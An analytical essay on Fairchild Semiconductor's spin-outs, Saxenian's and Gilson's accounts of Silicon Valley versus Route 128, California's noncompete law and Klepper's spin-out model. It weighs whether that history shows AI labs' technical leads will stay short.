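# Silicon Valley's semiconductor spin-outs as a precedent for the spread of know-how among AI labs

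## From Bell Labs to the Fairchild spin-outs, and the argument built on them

Silicon Valley takes its name from the semiconductor firms that grew up south of San Francisco from the late 1950s on. Most of them descend from one company, Fairchild Semiconductor, which eight scientists and engineers founded in 1957 after quitting another firm together. Fairchild's employees then left in groups to start competitors, mostly nearby, and those competitors' employees did the same. A spin-out is a new firm founded by people who worked for an existing firm in the same industry.

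This history bears on whether one AI lab could pull far ahead of the rest. A frontier lab (a company that trains AI models at or near the best current capability) might find a better method and keep it to itself for years, giving whoever controls the lab a capability nobody else could match. But the lead may last only months if the lab's engineers take the method to rivals.

### The transistor and Shockley's laboratory

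A semiconductor is a material, such as germanium or silicon, that conducts electricity better than glass but worse than copper. Engineers can tune how well it conducts by adding traces of other elements. A transistor is a small piece of such material in which a weak signal at one contact controls a stronger current between two others, so it can work as an amplifier or a switch. Computers consist largely of switches, so a small, cheap and reliable switch was very valuable.

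John Bardeen, Walter Brattain and William Shockley demonstrated the transistor on December 23, 1947 at Bell Telephone Laboratories in New Jersey, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T. AT&T later licensed its patents widely. Shockley felt stuck in middle management at Bell Labs and left in 1955. That September, he and Arnold Beckman, who ran an instrument company, agreed to set up a laboratory for making silicon transistors by diffusion, in which silicon is baked in a furnace with the desired impurities so that they seep into its surface. The laboratory opened in Mountain View, near the town where Shockley grew up.

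Shockley first tried to hire former colleagues from Bell Labs, but they turned him down. Riordan (2007), in *From Bell Labs to Silicon Valley*, describes the team he hired instead as young and talented, with Robert Noyce about the only one with much semiconductor experience. So Bell Labs' know-how had to reach California in other ways. Beckman had bought a license to the transistor patents, which gave the staff early copies of the papers from a Bell Labs symposium on silicon in January 1956. Shockley's former colleagues also came out to advise. The new staff spent most of the first year building or buying crystal growers and furnaces and learning to use them.

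The most important document was an unpublished paper by two Bell Labs chemists, Carl Frosch and Lincoln Derick, which AT&T's manufacturing arm mailed to Shockley in December 1956. It explained that a thin layer of silicon dioxide, a kind of glass, protects the silicon beneath it. By etching small holes in the layer, a manufacturer can let impurities in only at those points and so create fine patterns in the silicon. Shockley passed the paper around the laboratory. By the time the journal version appeared in September 1957, his staff were already working on ways to use the technique.

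### Fairchild, the planar process and the integrated circuit

By then Shockley had lost interest in the diffused transistor and was pushing the four-layer diode, a switch that was extremely hard to make uniformly. His staff wanted to bring a simpler product to market first, and they disliked how he managed them. On September 18, 1957, Shockley wrote in his notebook, "Group resigns." Eight people left: the physicists Robert Noyce, Jean Hoerni and Jay Last, the chemist Gordon Moore, the metallurgist Sheldon Roberts, and the engineers Eugene Kleiner, Victor Grinich and Julius Blank.

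They had been looking for an employer who would hire them as a team, but Arthur Rock, a young New York banker, suggested that they start a company instead. According to Morris and Penido's *How Did Silicon Valley Become Silicon Valley?*, more than 35 potential investors refused before Sherman Fairchild agreed. His firm, Fairchild Camera and Instrument, put up $1.38 million. The new company set up just over a mile from Shockley's laboratory and had prototype transistors by May 1958. Its first customer was IBM, which needed the transistors for a bomber's onboard computer. The new company's sales for 1958 passed $500,000.

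Workers finished those first transistors by etching away the oxide layer, because the industry, and Bell Labs especially, regarded it as dirty. This exposed the sensitive junctions in the silicon, which a stray speck of material could ruin. Tapping the metal case with a pencil eraser often made the device fail. Hoerni had proposed leaving the oxide in place in his notebook on December 1, 1957, but Fairchild was then about two months old and could not yet carry out the idea. He made it work in March 1959. In this planar process, Fairchild made the transistor under a protective oxide layer, left the layer on, and put all the electrical contacts on the same side of the silicon wafer.

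Manufacturers were making many transistors on one wafer, cutting them apart and attaching wires to each, and the transistors were then soldered together into circuits. In January 1959 Noyce wrote down a way to skip these steps by laying aluminum lines on top of the flat, insulating oxide to connect the components where they sat. The result is a monolithic integrated circuit, in which all the components are made in one piece of semiconductor. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments, in Dallas, had conceived a similar device some months earlier, but his version joined the components with separate wires. Last's group at Fairchild then needed nearly two years to turn Noyce's notes into a product. Fairchild announced its first integrated circuits in March 1961, half a year ahead of Texas Instruments by Riordan's account. The first of them held four transistors and five resistors (Laws, 2017, *Fairchild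 Semiconductor*).

### What the papers and patents left out

The four transistors took two years even though the principle was already on paper. The missing part was know-how, the practical knowledge of how to make something work. Much of it is tacit, meaning that people learn it by doing and find it hard to write down.

A simple calculation shows why it mattered so much. Suppose each transistor on a wafer works with probability p, independently of the others. A circuit of n transistors then works with probability pⁿ. If half the transistors are good, a four-transistor circuit works one time in sixteen. If 90 percent are good, a twenty-transistor circuit works about 12 percent of the time. Increasing the share of good transistors to 95 percent raises that to about 36 percent, so the factory can sell nearly three times as many circuits from the same wafers.

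Those points came from furnace temperatures, cleanliness and handling, and for years nobody fully understood them. Berlin (2001), in *Robert Noyce and Fairchild Semiconductor, 1957–1968*, calls these the "black magic" problems of the industry and attributes many of them to contamination. One of Fairchild's internal reports from 1961 describes a sharp increase in production of one transistor. The first batches failed because one furnace step ran too hot, and finding this out took nearly two weeks of work. Another report noted that trimming the oxide now helped, although a year earlier it had not. An engineer who had lived through this knew where to look when a batch failed, unlike a competitor who had only the patent. Even inside Fairchild the knowledge was hard to transfer, and processes that worked in the Palo Alto laboratory repeatedly caused trouble at the Mountain View plant.

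Still, the tacit part is easy to overstate, because important know-how was also written down. On Riordan's account, Frosch and Derick's paper gave Fairchild's founders a big head start on most of their competition. Bell Labs collected its transistor methods in volumes that the industry called "Ma Bell's cookbook". Fairchild had its own manual of production processes, which the first group to leave the company apparently took with them.

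### The departures

That group left in March 1959, when the company was eighteen months old. Ed Baldwin, whom Fairchild had hired as general manager because its founders had no business experience, took eight to ten senior people with him to start Rheem Semiconductor. Fairchild sued, claiming among other things that they had stolen the manual, which had later come back by mail in a plain envelope. For *Silicon Valley USA* (1971), the series that popularized the valley's name, the journalist Don Hoefler asked a senior Rheem man whether the story was true. "Sure it was," the man said, adding that the case had lost its force once the court heard how Fairchild's founders had treated Shockley. Rheem settled for $70,000 and a promise not to use one of Fairchild's process steps.

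Many more groups followed. The table lists the most important departures, with dates and founders taken from Hoefler and from *Fairchildren*, the Computer History Museum's guide to the companies descended from Fairchild.

| Firm | Year | Founders who came from Fairchild | What the firm set out to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rheem Semiconductor | 1959 | Ed Baldwin and a group of senior staff | Compete with Fairchild, with money from Rheem Manufacturing |
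| Amelco | 1961 | Jean Hoerni, Eugene Kleiner, Jay Last, Sheldon Roberts | Make integrated circuits for Teledyne's military and aerospace work |
| Signetics | 1961 | David James, Orville Baker and others | Make integrated circuits as an independent company |
| General Microelectronics | 1963 | Howard Bobb, James Ferguson, Robert Norman | Make metal-oxide-semiconductor (MOS) circuits, then slow and unstable but able to hold more transistors per chip |
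| National Semiconductor (restart) | 1967 | Charles Sporck, Floyd Kvamme, Pierre Lamond, Donald Valentine | Rebuild a failing Connecticut firm in Santa Clara |
| Intel | 1968 | Robert Noyce, Gordon Moore | Make memory chips to replace magnetic core storage |
| Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) | 1969 | Jerry Sanders and seven others | Make improved versions of popular circuits |

Money was part of the reason people left Fairchild. Fairchild Camera and Instrument bought out the founders in 1959, which made them well off and showed everyone else what they could gain by founding a company. Later employees got few stock options, and the parent in New York spent the semiconductor profits on acquisitions that Hoefler calls ill-advised. Sporck left for National largely over stock options. The eight who started AMD left after Lester Hogan arrived from Motorola in 1968 to run Fairchild and brought in other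 managers.

Technical disagreement explains much of the rest. The economist Steven Klepper (2007), in *Silicon Valley*, traces Amelco and Signetics to Fairchild's reluctance to push integrated circuits, which at first performed worse than separate components and threatened to put Fairchild in competition with its customers. Intel was founded partly because Moore was frustrated that Fairchild led the industry in MOS research but could not get MOS products out of its factory. Berlin finds two waves of departures and ties each to technology that looked ready to exploit: the planar process and the integrated circuit in 1961–63, and methods for putting far more components on one chip in 1968–69.

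Fairchild had few legal means of stopping any of this. California does not enforce most noncompetes, which are contract terms that bar employees from joining or founding a competitor for a period after they leave. Companies could still sue over trade secrets, confidential business information that the law protects against misappropriation whether or not the employee signed a noncompete. Fairchild did so twice in these years, against Rheem and General Microelectronics. The second suit ended with no payment. A former insider told Hoefler that General Microelectronics had picked a process it had no interest in and promised not to use it.

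Such suits could do more damage elsewhere. When Bernard Rothlein led a group out of Sperry in Connecticut to found the original National Semiconductor in 1959, Sperry sued and, according to Hoefler, severely weakened the young company. Hoefler thought a California court would not have taken Sperry's case seriously, but a journalist's guess about one lawsuit is weak evidence about the law.

### How many Fairchildren?

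Writers on Silicon Valley often cite the number of Fairchild's descendants as a measure of how far its know-how spread. The counts range from about two dozen to more than 2,000 because people have counted different things.

Hoefler counted only Bay Area makers of monolithic integrated circuits. There were 23 at the start of 1971, and Hoefler traced all but two of them to Fairchild. The trade association SEMI later extended Hoefler's family tree, and its 1986 chart is the source of the best-known figure. The Computer History Museum counts 126 semiconductor companies on the chart and Laws counts 125, while Kenney and Patton (2006), in *The Coevolution of Technologies and Institutions*, report 134 spin-outs from "Fairchild and its successor firms". SEMI printed several versions, which may explain the differences. Kenney and Patton's wording is the most useful of the three because it makes clear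 that the total includes later generations of spin-outs, such as a firm that came out of Intel in 1983, as well as direct ones such as Amelco.

Klepper worked partly from the same chart and found 24 direct spin-outs of Fairchild up to 1986. The figure is so much lower because Klepper gives every firm one parent, the previous employer of the founder listed first. This rule produces some odd results. Hoerni, who invented the planar process at Fairchild, founded Intersil in 1967 after a spell at Union Carbide, so Intersil does not count as a Fairchild spin-out. The count includes National, although Sperry engineers had founded it eight years before Sporck arrived. In *The Origin and Growth of Industry Clusters*, Klepper (2009) defends including National by arguing that Sporck's team in effect created a new firm.

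The largest tallies include companies outside the semiconductor industry. In 2014 the research group Endeavor Insight, for which Morris and Penido wrote, traced 92 listed Bay Area technology companies to Fairchild's founders and employees and put their combined value at about $2.1 trillion. Morris and Penido treat mentoring and investment by Fairchild's founders as part of the same process as spin-outs. The museum's guide goes further and includes the software company Oracle, partly because it received money from Sequoia Capital, a venture fund started by a former Fairchild marketing manager. The website All About Circuits credits Fairchild with more than 2,000 spin-outs.

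For an argument about the spread of know-how, the lowest number is probably the best one. Someone who went straight from Fairchild to founding a chip company knew how Fairchild ran its furnaces. A founder two generations of spin-outs later may have known something derived from those methods. Oracle's founders took money from Sequoia, but there is no reason to think they learned anything about making chips through that investment.

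Even the count of 24 captures only part of the movement, because engineers also moved between existing firms, and family trees of spin-outs don't show those moves. Berlin reports that some sixty Motorola employees followed Hogan to Fairchild within two years. Frank Wanlass, who helped drive Fairchild's early MOS work, went to General Microelectronics and then to General Instrument, and Fairchild's MOS effort became patchy after he left.

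### The precedent argument

The argument depends on distinguishing a technical lead from a commercial one. A technical lead is how long one firm can do something before its nearest rival can. A commercial lead is an advantage in sales or market share, and it can outlast the technical one. Texas Instruments brought out the first silicon transistor in 1954 and, according to Klepper, had two to three years before competitors caught up. Its technical lead was over by about 1957, but it was the largest company in the industry that year, with 20 percent of the market, and was still among the leading producers in the 1980s.

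The argument from Silicon Valley to AI concerns technical leads first of all. It has five premises:

1. Semiconductor engineers moved often between firms and founded rivals to their old employers.
2. They carried know-how that those rivals could not have obtained otherwise.
3. This movement kept technical leads short.
4. It also kept the firms' strategies similar.
5. AI labs share the features of the semiconductor industry that made this so.

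If all five hold, no AI lab is likely to stay far ahead for long, and the leading labs will probably keep pursuing similar plans.

The record of departures supports the first premise well. The second is harder to support. Fairchild's founders brought skills from Shockley's laboratory that few other people had, but some of what they knew had reached that laboratory by mail, under a patent license. A rival with the same license and enough patience might have learned much of that too.

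The third premise claims both that leads were short and that mobility was the reason. The half-year between Fairchild's integrated circuits and those of Texas Instruments supports the first claim but not the second, because Texas Instruments was a Dallas company, not a Fairchild spin-out, and Kilby had started on the problem before Noyce did. Two capable firms working on the same problem can finish close together without exchanging employees. Gordon Moore and Kevin Davis (2001), in *Learning the Silicon Valley Way*, also stress how large the technological opportunity was, and a field with that much left to discover may have had room for many firms whether or not engineers moved between them.

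The founding stories are mixed on whether the spin-outs' strategies resembled Fairchild's. AMD's was very similar, since it set out to improve on circuits that Fairchild and Texas Instruments already sold. But Amelco, Signetics and Intel were started by people who wanted to do something Fairchild was neglecting.

The fifth premise applies the argument to AI, and the cost of starting a firm is an obvious reason to question it. Eight people could leave Shockley and compete within a year on $1.38 million. Kenney and Patton note that Fairchild baked its early chips in converted pizza ovens, and that by 1975 a chip factory cost around $50 million. As factories became more expensive, fewer new firms entered, until start-ups in the 1980s found that they could design chips and pay someone else to make them.

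## Saxenian and Gilson: open networks and unenforceable noncompetes

Researchers usually test whether the free movement of engineers mattered by comparing Silicon Valley with the electronics companies along Route 128, a highway around Boston. In the 1950s the Boston companies were well ahead. AnnaLee Saxenian, in *Regional Advantage* (1994), argued from more than a hundred interviews that Silicon Valley overtook them because people and know-how moved easily between its firms, while Boston's firms kept both to themselves. Ronald Gilson, in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999), accepted that description but attributed the difference to a California statute that made noncompetes unenforceable.

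### Job-hopping, phone calls and specialist suppliers

Silicon Valley passed Route 128 in semiconductors before 1970, as the employment figures that Gilson takes from Saxenian's book show.

| Employees in semiconductors and electronic components | 1959 | 1970 | 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley | 10,000 | 28,500 | 64,000 |
| Route 128 | 27,500 | 19,500 | 19,000 |

Route 128 did well for longer in computers. Its companies led the market for minicomputers, which were smaller and cheaper than IBM's mainframes but larger than personal computers. *Inside-Out* (Saxenian, 1996), a short restatement of the book's case, reports that the two regions had about the same number of technology jobs in 1975. Over the next fifteen years Silicon Valley added some 150,000, three times as many as Route 128. Costs can't explain this, because land and labor were more expensive in Silicon Valley and tax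 rates were about the same. Cuts in defense spending don't explain it either, since the Massachusetts downturn began in 1984, when military contracts to the region were still growing.

Saxenian's own explanation starts with job-hopping. *Institutions and the Growth of Silicon Valley*, which grew out of a 1989 paper, puts annual turnover in the region's small technology firms at close to 60 percent during the 1970s. Changing jobs was easy because other employers were nearby. One engineer told her, "You just drove off in another direction on Monday morning." Noyce, by then at Intel, wrote in 1982 that this mobility quickly spread new techniques in design, production and marketing throughout the industry.

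Engineers also helped former colleagues who now worked for competitors. Many of them knew each other from Fairchild. At an industry conference in Sunnyvale in 1969, fewer than two dozen of the 400 people present had never worked for the company. One semiconductor executive described frequent calls from people stuck on a technical problem who asked whether he had seen it before. In the example he gave, he had seen it seven or eight years earlier. The story is good evidence that engineers shared old fixes, but it doesn't show that they gave away anything that still gave their employer a lead.

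Specialized suppliers made up the rest of the system. Engineers left chip companies to make furnaces, cameras and testing machines for the whole industry, so a new chip company could buy equipment that Shockley's staff had spent much of their first year building or tracking down. In an interview with Salon (1997), Saxenian called this network of subcontractors "a great source of flexibility for the regional economy."

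Route 128's large firms made most things themselves. The biggest, Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), designed and built nearly all the hardware and software in its computers, and it cut ties with employees who left. Saxenian compares it with Hewlett-Packard, which also made minicomputers and was about the same size. Both were slow to see that customers wanted cheaper machines built to open standards. Hewlett-Packard then bought more from outside suppliers and moved to these machines, and in 1990 it earned $771 million while DEC lost $95 million.

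Saxenian's other pair of companies made workstations, powerful desktop computers for engineers. Apollo, near Boston, brought out the first in 1980. Sun started in Silicon Valley two years later. It bought almost all its parts from other companies and published its specifications so that anyone could copy its machines. By the time a rival had copied one model, Sun was selling the next, and it passed Apollo in 1987.

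Apollo had a two-year head start on Sun, the kind of technical lead the precedent argument is about, but job-hopping doesn't seem to have ended it. Sun won by using open standards and parts bought from suppliers. More than a dozen Apollo managers joined Sun, but only in the late 1980s, when Sun was already pulling ahead, and there is no sign that they brought the technology behind its success.

DEC's laboratory in Palo Alto may be the most telling case because it allows a comparison of the same company in two regions. Tom Furlong, who ran workstation groups for DEC on both coasts, said that bringing a machine to market took twice as long and many more people in Massachusetts than in Palo Alto, where he could buy what he needed from small companies nearby. Furlong later left DEC for a Silicon Valley company, so he may have been biased against the Massachusetts headquarters. But other insiders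 complained that the laboratory's discoveries did more for Sun and the chip designer MIPS than for DEC. By their account, technical papers and local meetings spread the know-how to competitors quickly, without anyone changing jobs.

### Why trade secret law rarely held anyone back

Gilson thought culture was an incomplete explanation. Engineers who often change jobs will come to see it as normal, so frequent moves may produce the culture that approves of them. To find out what let engineers start moving in one region and not the other, he looked at what an employer could do when an engineer left for a competitor.

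An employer in either state could sue over trade secrets. It had to show that the information was valuable because others did not know it, that the old employer had made reasonable efforts to keep it secret, and that the new employer had misused it. Each of these is hard to prove when the information is in someone's head. An engineer may keep using general skill and knowledge of the industry but not the old employer's secrets, and with tacit know-how nobody can say exactly which is which. The knowledge that a certain furnace setting ruins the batch could count as either. Elaborate secrecy rules also get in the way of work, so staff ignore them, and a rule that everyone ignored hurts the employer's case more than having no rule.

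Judges could rarely settle trade secret disputes without a trial, so the cases were slow and expensive. Gilson notes that the delay favored defendants. The employer also had to identify its secret to the court, which risked exposing it further.

Inventions were no easier for employers to keep, because the law treated an invention as complete only once the inventor had the whole idea and some objective proof of it, written or otherwise. Before that point the idea belonged to the employee, so an engineer with a half-formed design could write nothing down, resign, and finish it at a new company.

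A noncompete avoids all these difficulties, because the employer doesn't need to prove that anyone used a secret. It keeps the person out of competing work, typically for one or two years, and in a fast-moving industry much of what they know is out of date by the end. Massachusetts courts enforced noncompetes that were reasonable in length and territory. Employers won eight of ten decisions there on preliminary injunctions (early orders that hold until trial) between February 1994 and July 1996. But that sample is small, includes only disputes that employers thought worth taking to court, and dates from a decade after Route 128's troubles began.

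### What the early lawsuits achieved

Fairchild's two suits against former employees fit this account fairly well, but they also show that a weak case could do harm. Rheem settled for a small sum, yet Hoefler writes that the suit crippled the company in other ways. Raytheon bought Rheem after it had been in business for two and a half years.

Fairchild did not sue when Sporck took a group to National in 1967, potentially the most damaging departure up to then. Hoefler suggests two nonlegal reasons: Sporck was close to Fairchild's top managers, and several Fairchild insiders had little reason to sue because they stood to profit from National's stock, which they had bought very cheaply before the move became public.

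In the biggest of the early cases, Fairchild was the defendant. Lester Hogan was a director of Motorola and ran its semiconductor division in Phoenix, which had about 16,000 employees in August 1968, according to the court's summary in *Motorola, Inc. v. Fairchild Camera and Instrument Corp* (1973). Earlier that year he had been negotiating to take a group of executives to General Instrument. He took them to Fairchild instead, and Motorola sued Fairchild, Hogan and the others who had left. It sued in federal court in Arizona, so the case did not test how California's courts treated departing employees. The case went to trial, and the opinion is dated March 13, 1973, more than four and a half years after the move. A ruling that late might have brought Motorola money but could not have restored a technical lead.

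Even a quick victory had limited value, because the most an employer could recover was the head start it would have had anyway. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California and Arizona, held in 1965 that an injunction over a stolen trade secret should last about as long as an honest competitor would need to catch up once the secret was public. The case-law site Syfert lists later decisions that relied on this rule, including one that barred a ski company from using a design for two years.

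### Why each firm wanted to hold its staff

Gilson argues that each company does best when other companies' engineers can leave and its own cannot, so even if free movement made the whole region richer, companies could not be relied on to allow it without help from the law.

Suppose ten firms share a region. Each firm that lets its engineers leave for the others loses know-how worth $5 million a year, and each of the other nine gains $1 million from it. Economists call this gain a knowledge spillover, a benefit from one firm's research or experience that goes to firms that did not pay for it. If all ten allow free movement, each gains $9 million and loses $5 million, for a net gain of $4 million. But a firm that stops its own engineers from leaving while the others let theirs go keeps the whole $9 million. Because every firm has this incentive, all ten restrain their staff and none gains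 anything.

More generally, let c be what a firm loses when it lets people go and b what each of the other firms gains. With n firms, free movement leaves every firm better off when (n − 1)b is greater than c, but whatever the others do, each firm gains c by restraining its own people. With four firms and the same figures, each would gain three and lose five, so free movement would leave them all worse off unless each learned more from every leaver.

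California's ban on noncompetes took away companies' best tool for keeping employees from joining competitors. Each company could learn for itself that trying to hold people wasted money, so companies did not have to trust each other or agree on anything. They settled for hiring from one another, and a culture that approved of job-hopping developed from the practice.

Companies that disliked this could have left. Gilson treats their choice to stay or leave as a rough test of whether the spillovers were worth the losses, and notes that Silicon Valley firms moved assembly work to cheaper places but mostly kept research where it was. His other example is the drug company Novartis, which in 1998 chose La Jolla, in southern California, for a $250 million genetics institute. He admits that Novartis already had a $200 million agreement with a research institute next to the site, which seems enough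 by itself to explain the choice.

Employers could also have paid less because engineers were getting valuable training they could take anywhere. Gilson found no evidence that they did. He takes this as a sign that employers gained from the arrangement overall, though a shortage of engineers would also have kept pay high.

### A New York code in California

The rule against noncompetes comes from a civil code that David Dudley Field drafted for New York. Field, a New York lawyer who wanted to replace judge-made law with written codes, finished the draft in 1865. One section voided any contract that kept a person from "exercising a lawful trade or business," with exceptions for people who sold a business or dissolved a partnership. New York's legislature passed the code twice, but the governor vetoed it both times.

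California needed a code more urgently because it had entered the Union in 1850 with a confusing mixture of Spanish, Mexican and English law. A commission appointed in 1870 adopted almost all of Field's draft, and the legislature enacted it in 1872. In 1941 lawmakers moved the section to the Business and Professions Code, where it became section 16600.

Field probably wasn't thinking about employees. In his note to the section, he complained that courts had allowed contracts in restraint of trade "to a very dangerous extent" and cited two cases. One concerned a share in a Hudson River steamboat, and the other concerned the sale of a law practice whose seller had agreed not to compete anywhere in Great Britain for twenty years. The California cases that the commissioners added weren't about employees either.

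This history helps Gilson's argument, because a law from 1872 cannot be a product of Silicon Valley's culture or of lobbying by its firms. But the law was not enough on its own. Dakota Territory adopted a similar code in 1877 and Montana did in 1895, and neither became a center of the chip industry. In his account, universities and military money, not section 16600, started the technology industries in both Silicon Valley and Massachusetts. Massachusetts law did little harm at that stage because the university laboratories probably never asked their scientists for noncompetes. Scientists from one MIT laboratory founded more than fifty companies, including DEC. The law mattered later, when the first products matured and each region needed people to leave established companies and try something else.

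Gilson also limits his claim to certain industries. Free movement helps others build on a discovery but makes the original research less rewarding to pay for. In computers, where each advance builds on earlier ones, he thinks the benefit outweighs the loss. Rewarding the first inventor matters more for an invention that stands largely on its own, such as the ballpoint pen, an example he borrows from work on patents. The age of the industry also matters, because tacit know-how is most important while an industry is young and less important once production becomes standard. He therefore advises other states to look at their own industries before copying California. Saxenian similarly worries that Silicon Valley companies have little reason to pay for training or research when their engineers keep leaving.

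### How strict California really was

Critics of this account object that California never completely banned noncompetes. In 1958 the state's supreme court remarked that a noncompete might be valid if an employer needed it to protect trade secrets. Gilson knew of such remarks but had found no California case that enforced a noncompete on that basis.

The federal courts were friendlier to employers. In 1987 the Ninth Circuit held that California law allowed a noncompete that barred someone from only a narrow part of their profession, and it upheld another on the same ground in 1997. It also ruled in the 1980s that federal pension law overrode section 16600, so a company could make some deferred pay conditional on an employee not competing. The California Supreme Court rejected the narrow exception only in 2008, in *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen*, and even then left open the question about trade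 secrets.

These rulings are relevant to the comparison with Route 128 in the 1980s and 1990s, but most came too late to affect Fairchild. A 1987 decision could not have influenced engineers deciding whether to follow Hoerni in 1961 or Noyce in 1968. Only the remark about trade secrets could have influenced them, and the known suits over Fairchild's spin-outs don't appear to have been based on noncompetes.

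That leaves a gap in Gilson's argument. He says that employers tried to stop departing employees in court, failed, and gave up. To support this, he needs cases in which a company relied on a noncompete and lost because of section 16600. The surviving examples from the Fairchild years are a few trade secret disputes, which by his account would have ended much the same way in Massachusetts.

The critics also argue that employers had other ways to hold people. A company can promise stock that employees receive only if they stay several years. It can also threaten a trade secret suit, and such suits sometimes worked even in Silicon Valley. Gilson notes that in 1996 a Santa Clara County court barred five engineers who had left AMD for Hyundai from working on a particular technology in their new jobs.

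Stock was probably the stronger of the two. Fairchild's parent company gave out little stock and lost people steadily. Philco-Ford repeated the mistake when it bought General Microelectronics in 1966 and put the staff back on plain salaries. That year Howard Bobb led a group out to found American Micro-Systems, which by Hoefler's account still had close to half the market for MOS circuits at the start of 1971. Philco-Ford shut the California operation in 1968, after losses had passed $1 million a month and more key people were planning to leave together.

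California employers could use stock and trade secret suits as substitutes for noncompetes, but Massachusetts employers could use all three. The substitutes therefore narrow the legal difference between the states without removing it.

A later episode fits less well with the claim that companies gain collectively from free movement. From 2005, Apple, Google and other Silicon Valley companies reportedly made unwritten agreements not to hire each other's staff, which they dropped after the Justice Department brought an antitrust case. When these companies coordinated, they chose to restrict movement. Gilson could answer that a few large employers wanted to hold down wages, and that the agreements didn't include start-ups, which gain most from hiring people who leave other companies. That seems a fair answer, but it means the region's firms never had a single common interest for the law to serve.

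### Boston's spin-outs and the personal computer

Engineers often changed employers in Massachusetts too. Engineers from DEC founded Data General in 1968, and a group from Honeywell founded Prime in 1972. Apollo came out of Prime, and Saxenian reports that its whole management team moved with the founder. Interviews at 22 Massachusetts computer companies between 1965 and 1975 traced half of their products directly to technology from a previous employer. State law did not stop these moves, and Massachusetts courts were less strict than the contrast with California suggests. From 1974 they enforced noncompetes only to protect trade secrets, confidential information or a company's goodwill, and they often shortened the ones they upheld.

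Saxenian can reply that this was still much less movement than in California. She found only one successful spin-out from DEC, while former Hewlett-Packard executives started more than 18 companies between 1974 and 1984. Gilson cites a count in which semiconductor engineers who held patents changed jobs within Silicon Valley eight times as often as within the Route 128 area. Neither comparison shows that noncompetes caused the gap. Engineers in Silicon Valley also had more companies to move to and, from the late 1970s, much more venture capital. Northern California firms received about $9 billion of it in the 1980s, three times as much as Massachusetts firms.

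The main rival explanation for Route 128's decline is the personal computer. Boston's largest companies depended on minicomputers, and they lost customers to cheap desktop machines after IBM launched its personal computer in 1981 with an Intel microprocessor. On this view, the two regions diverged by luck, because Silicon Valley happened to make a component used in many products, including the desktop computers that replaced Boston's minicomputers.

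Saxenian's best answer is Hewlett-Packard, which faced the same threat as DEC and adapted to it. But DEC's president, a founder of the company, was still calling personal computers "snake oil" in 1985, and his stubbornness, rather than regional culture or the law, could explain much of the difference between the two companies.

The personal computer also doesn't explain the semiconductor figures, because Silicon Valley's chip industry had passed Boston's by 1970, before anyone sold a microprocessor. Employees' freedom to change jobs under section 16600 could still explain that lead.

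Chance is another factor. Shockley tried to set up his semiconductor business at Raytheon, near Boston, before he went to California. Hoefler writes that he wanted a guarantee of $1 million over three years and left after a month when the company refused. If Raytheon had agreed, Noyce and Moore might have learned the trade in Massachusetts and quit to found their company there. It is impossible to know whether a noncompete would then have stopped them. Klepper's account of the region gives the law a much smaller role and mainly emphasizes how good Fairchild was and what its spin-outs learned from it.

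## Klepper: spin-outs inherit their parents' abilities

Klepper thought Silicon Valley's chip firms did well because most of them descended from good firms. He doubted that being in the Valley made a firm do better, which Saxenian and Gilson both assume when she credits its networks and he credits its law. Good firms produce more spin-outs than poor ones, their spin-outs perform better, and founders rarely move far from home. So if an industry's first outstanding firm happens to start in a particular place, a cluster can grow around it even if the place offers nothing special.

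In Klepper's theory, know-how passes mainly from a leading firm to the companies its senior people start, whereas Saxenian describes it reaching almost any nearby firm through job changes, phone calls and suppliers. If Klepper is right, a mediocre firm near a leading one would learn little from it.

### A model with two kinds of firm

Klepper's model divides firms into high-competence firms, which are larger and more profitable, and low-competence firms. A new firm's type depends on what its founders did before. Founders from outside the industry always start low-competence firms, and so do people who leave a low-competence employer. People who leave a high-competence employer start another high-competence firm with probability s, because they may not manage to reproduce what they learned. Established companies from related industries can also enter, and the best of them may be high-competence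 too.

Potential founders start a firm only if they expect a profit. Let H be the probability that someone able to start a high-competence firm does so, and L the probability for someone able to start only a low-competence one, with H larger than L. Senior employees of low-competence firms found spin-outs with probability L. At high-competence firms, where a senior employee has probability s of being able to start a high-competence firm, the probability is sH + (1 − s)L, which is always larger than L.

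Suppose s is 0.4, H is 0.7 and L is 0.2. Of 100 potential founders at low-competence firms, 20 start companies, none of them high-competence. Of 100 at high-competence firms, 40 start companies, 28 of them high-competence. Those 28 then produce spin-outs at the higher rate too, and since everyone in the model stays in their home region, high-competence firms cluster around the first one. Luck raises or lowers each firm's profits every year, and low-competence firms fail more often because they have less profit to absorb bad luck.

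In Klepper's model, location has no effect on profits, so only spin-outs should do unusually well in a cluster, mainly those of leading firms. If the region itself helped, outsiders' start-ups and established companies would also enter more often and last longer there.

### What happened to 623 chip makers

To test this, Klepper used a trade directory to list 623 firms that began making integrated circuits between 1965 and 1987, 85 of them in the Silicon Valley area. He could not trace the founders of all 623, so for parentage he relied mostly on firms with sales large enough to appear in the annual lists of a consultancy, Integrated Circuit Engineering. Of these, 101 had entered by 1986, and he traced the origins of 92. In Silicon Valley, 53 of the 56 traced firms were spin-outs, compared with 15 of 36 elsewhere.

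Of the 91 spin-outs Klepper identified, 73 came from leading firms, meaning those that ranked among the top 20 by sales at some point. Fairchild had 24, followed by National with nine and Intel with six, both of which he counts as Fairchild spin-outs. The count is broader for parents in the Valley, where it includes small spin-outs from SEMI's family tree, than for parents elsewhere, where it includes only spin-outs that made the consultancy's lists. Among spin-outs on those lists, Fairchild had 14 of 53.

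Leading firms were also well over ten times larger than the rest, so they produced fewer spin-outs for their size. Klepper replies that founders were usually senior people, and a firm with ten times the staff doesn't have ten times as many people who could run a company. Nineteen of the 73 spin-outs from top-20 parents reached the top 20 themselves, compared with two of the 18 from lesser parents. These numbers are too small to rule out chance, but the founders of those two had worked at a top-20 firm earlier in their careers.

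Klepper's main test compares firms' survival. Before taking parentage into account, he found that Valley firms stopped making integrated circuits at a 28 percent lower annual rate than firms outside the country's four main electronics regions. He then separated out 29 spin-outs whose parents had recently been in the top 20. Their exit rate was 84 percent lower than that of other entrants, and the advantage of the remaining Valley firms shrank to about 1 percent. Boston's firms kept a 25 percent lower exit rate, which is surprising if Route 128 was a poor place to make chips, but the statistical evidence for this difference is weak.

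The weak point of this test is how Klepper measured parentage. He could trace it consistently only for firms on the consultancy's lists, and a firm got onto the lists by growing large. Large firms tend to last, so some of the 84 percent probably reflects size. He acknowledges this, but argues that the bias should be about the same in every region. The bias may still matter, because 22 of the 29 spin-outs were in the Valley. If being there helped them grow, separating them from other firms would hide the regional advantage he was looking for.

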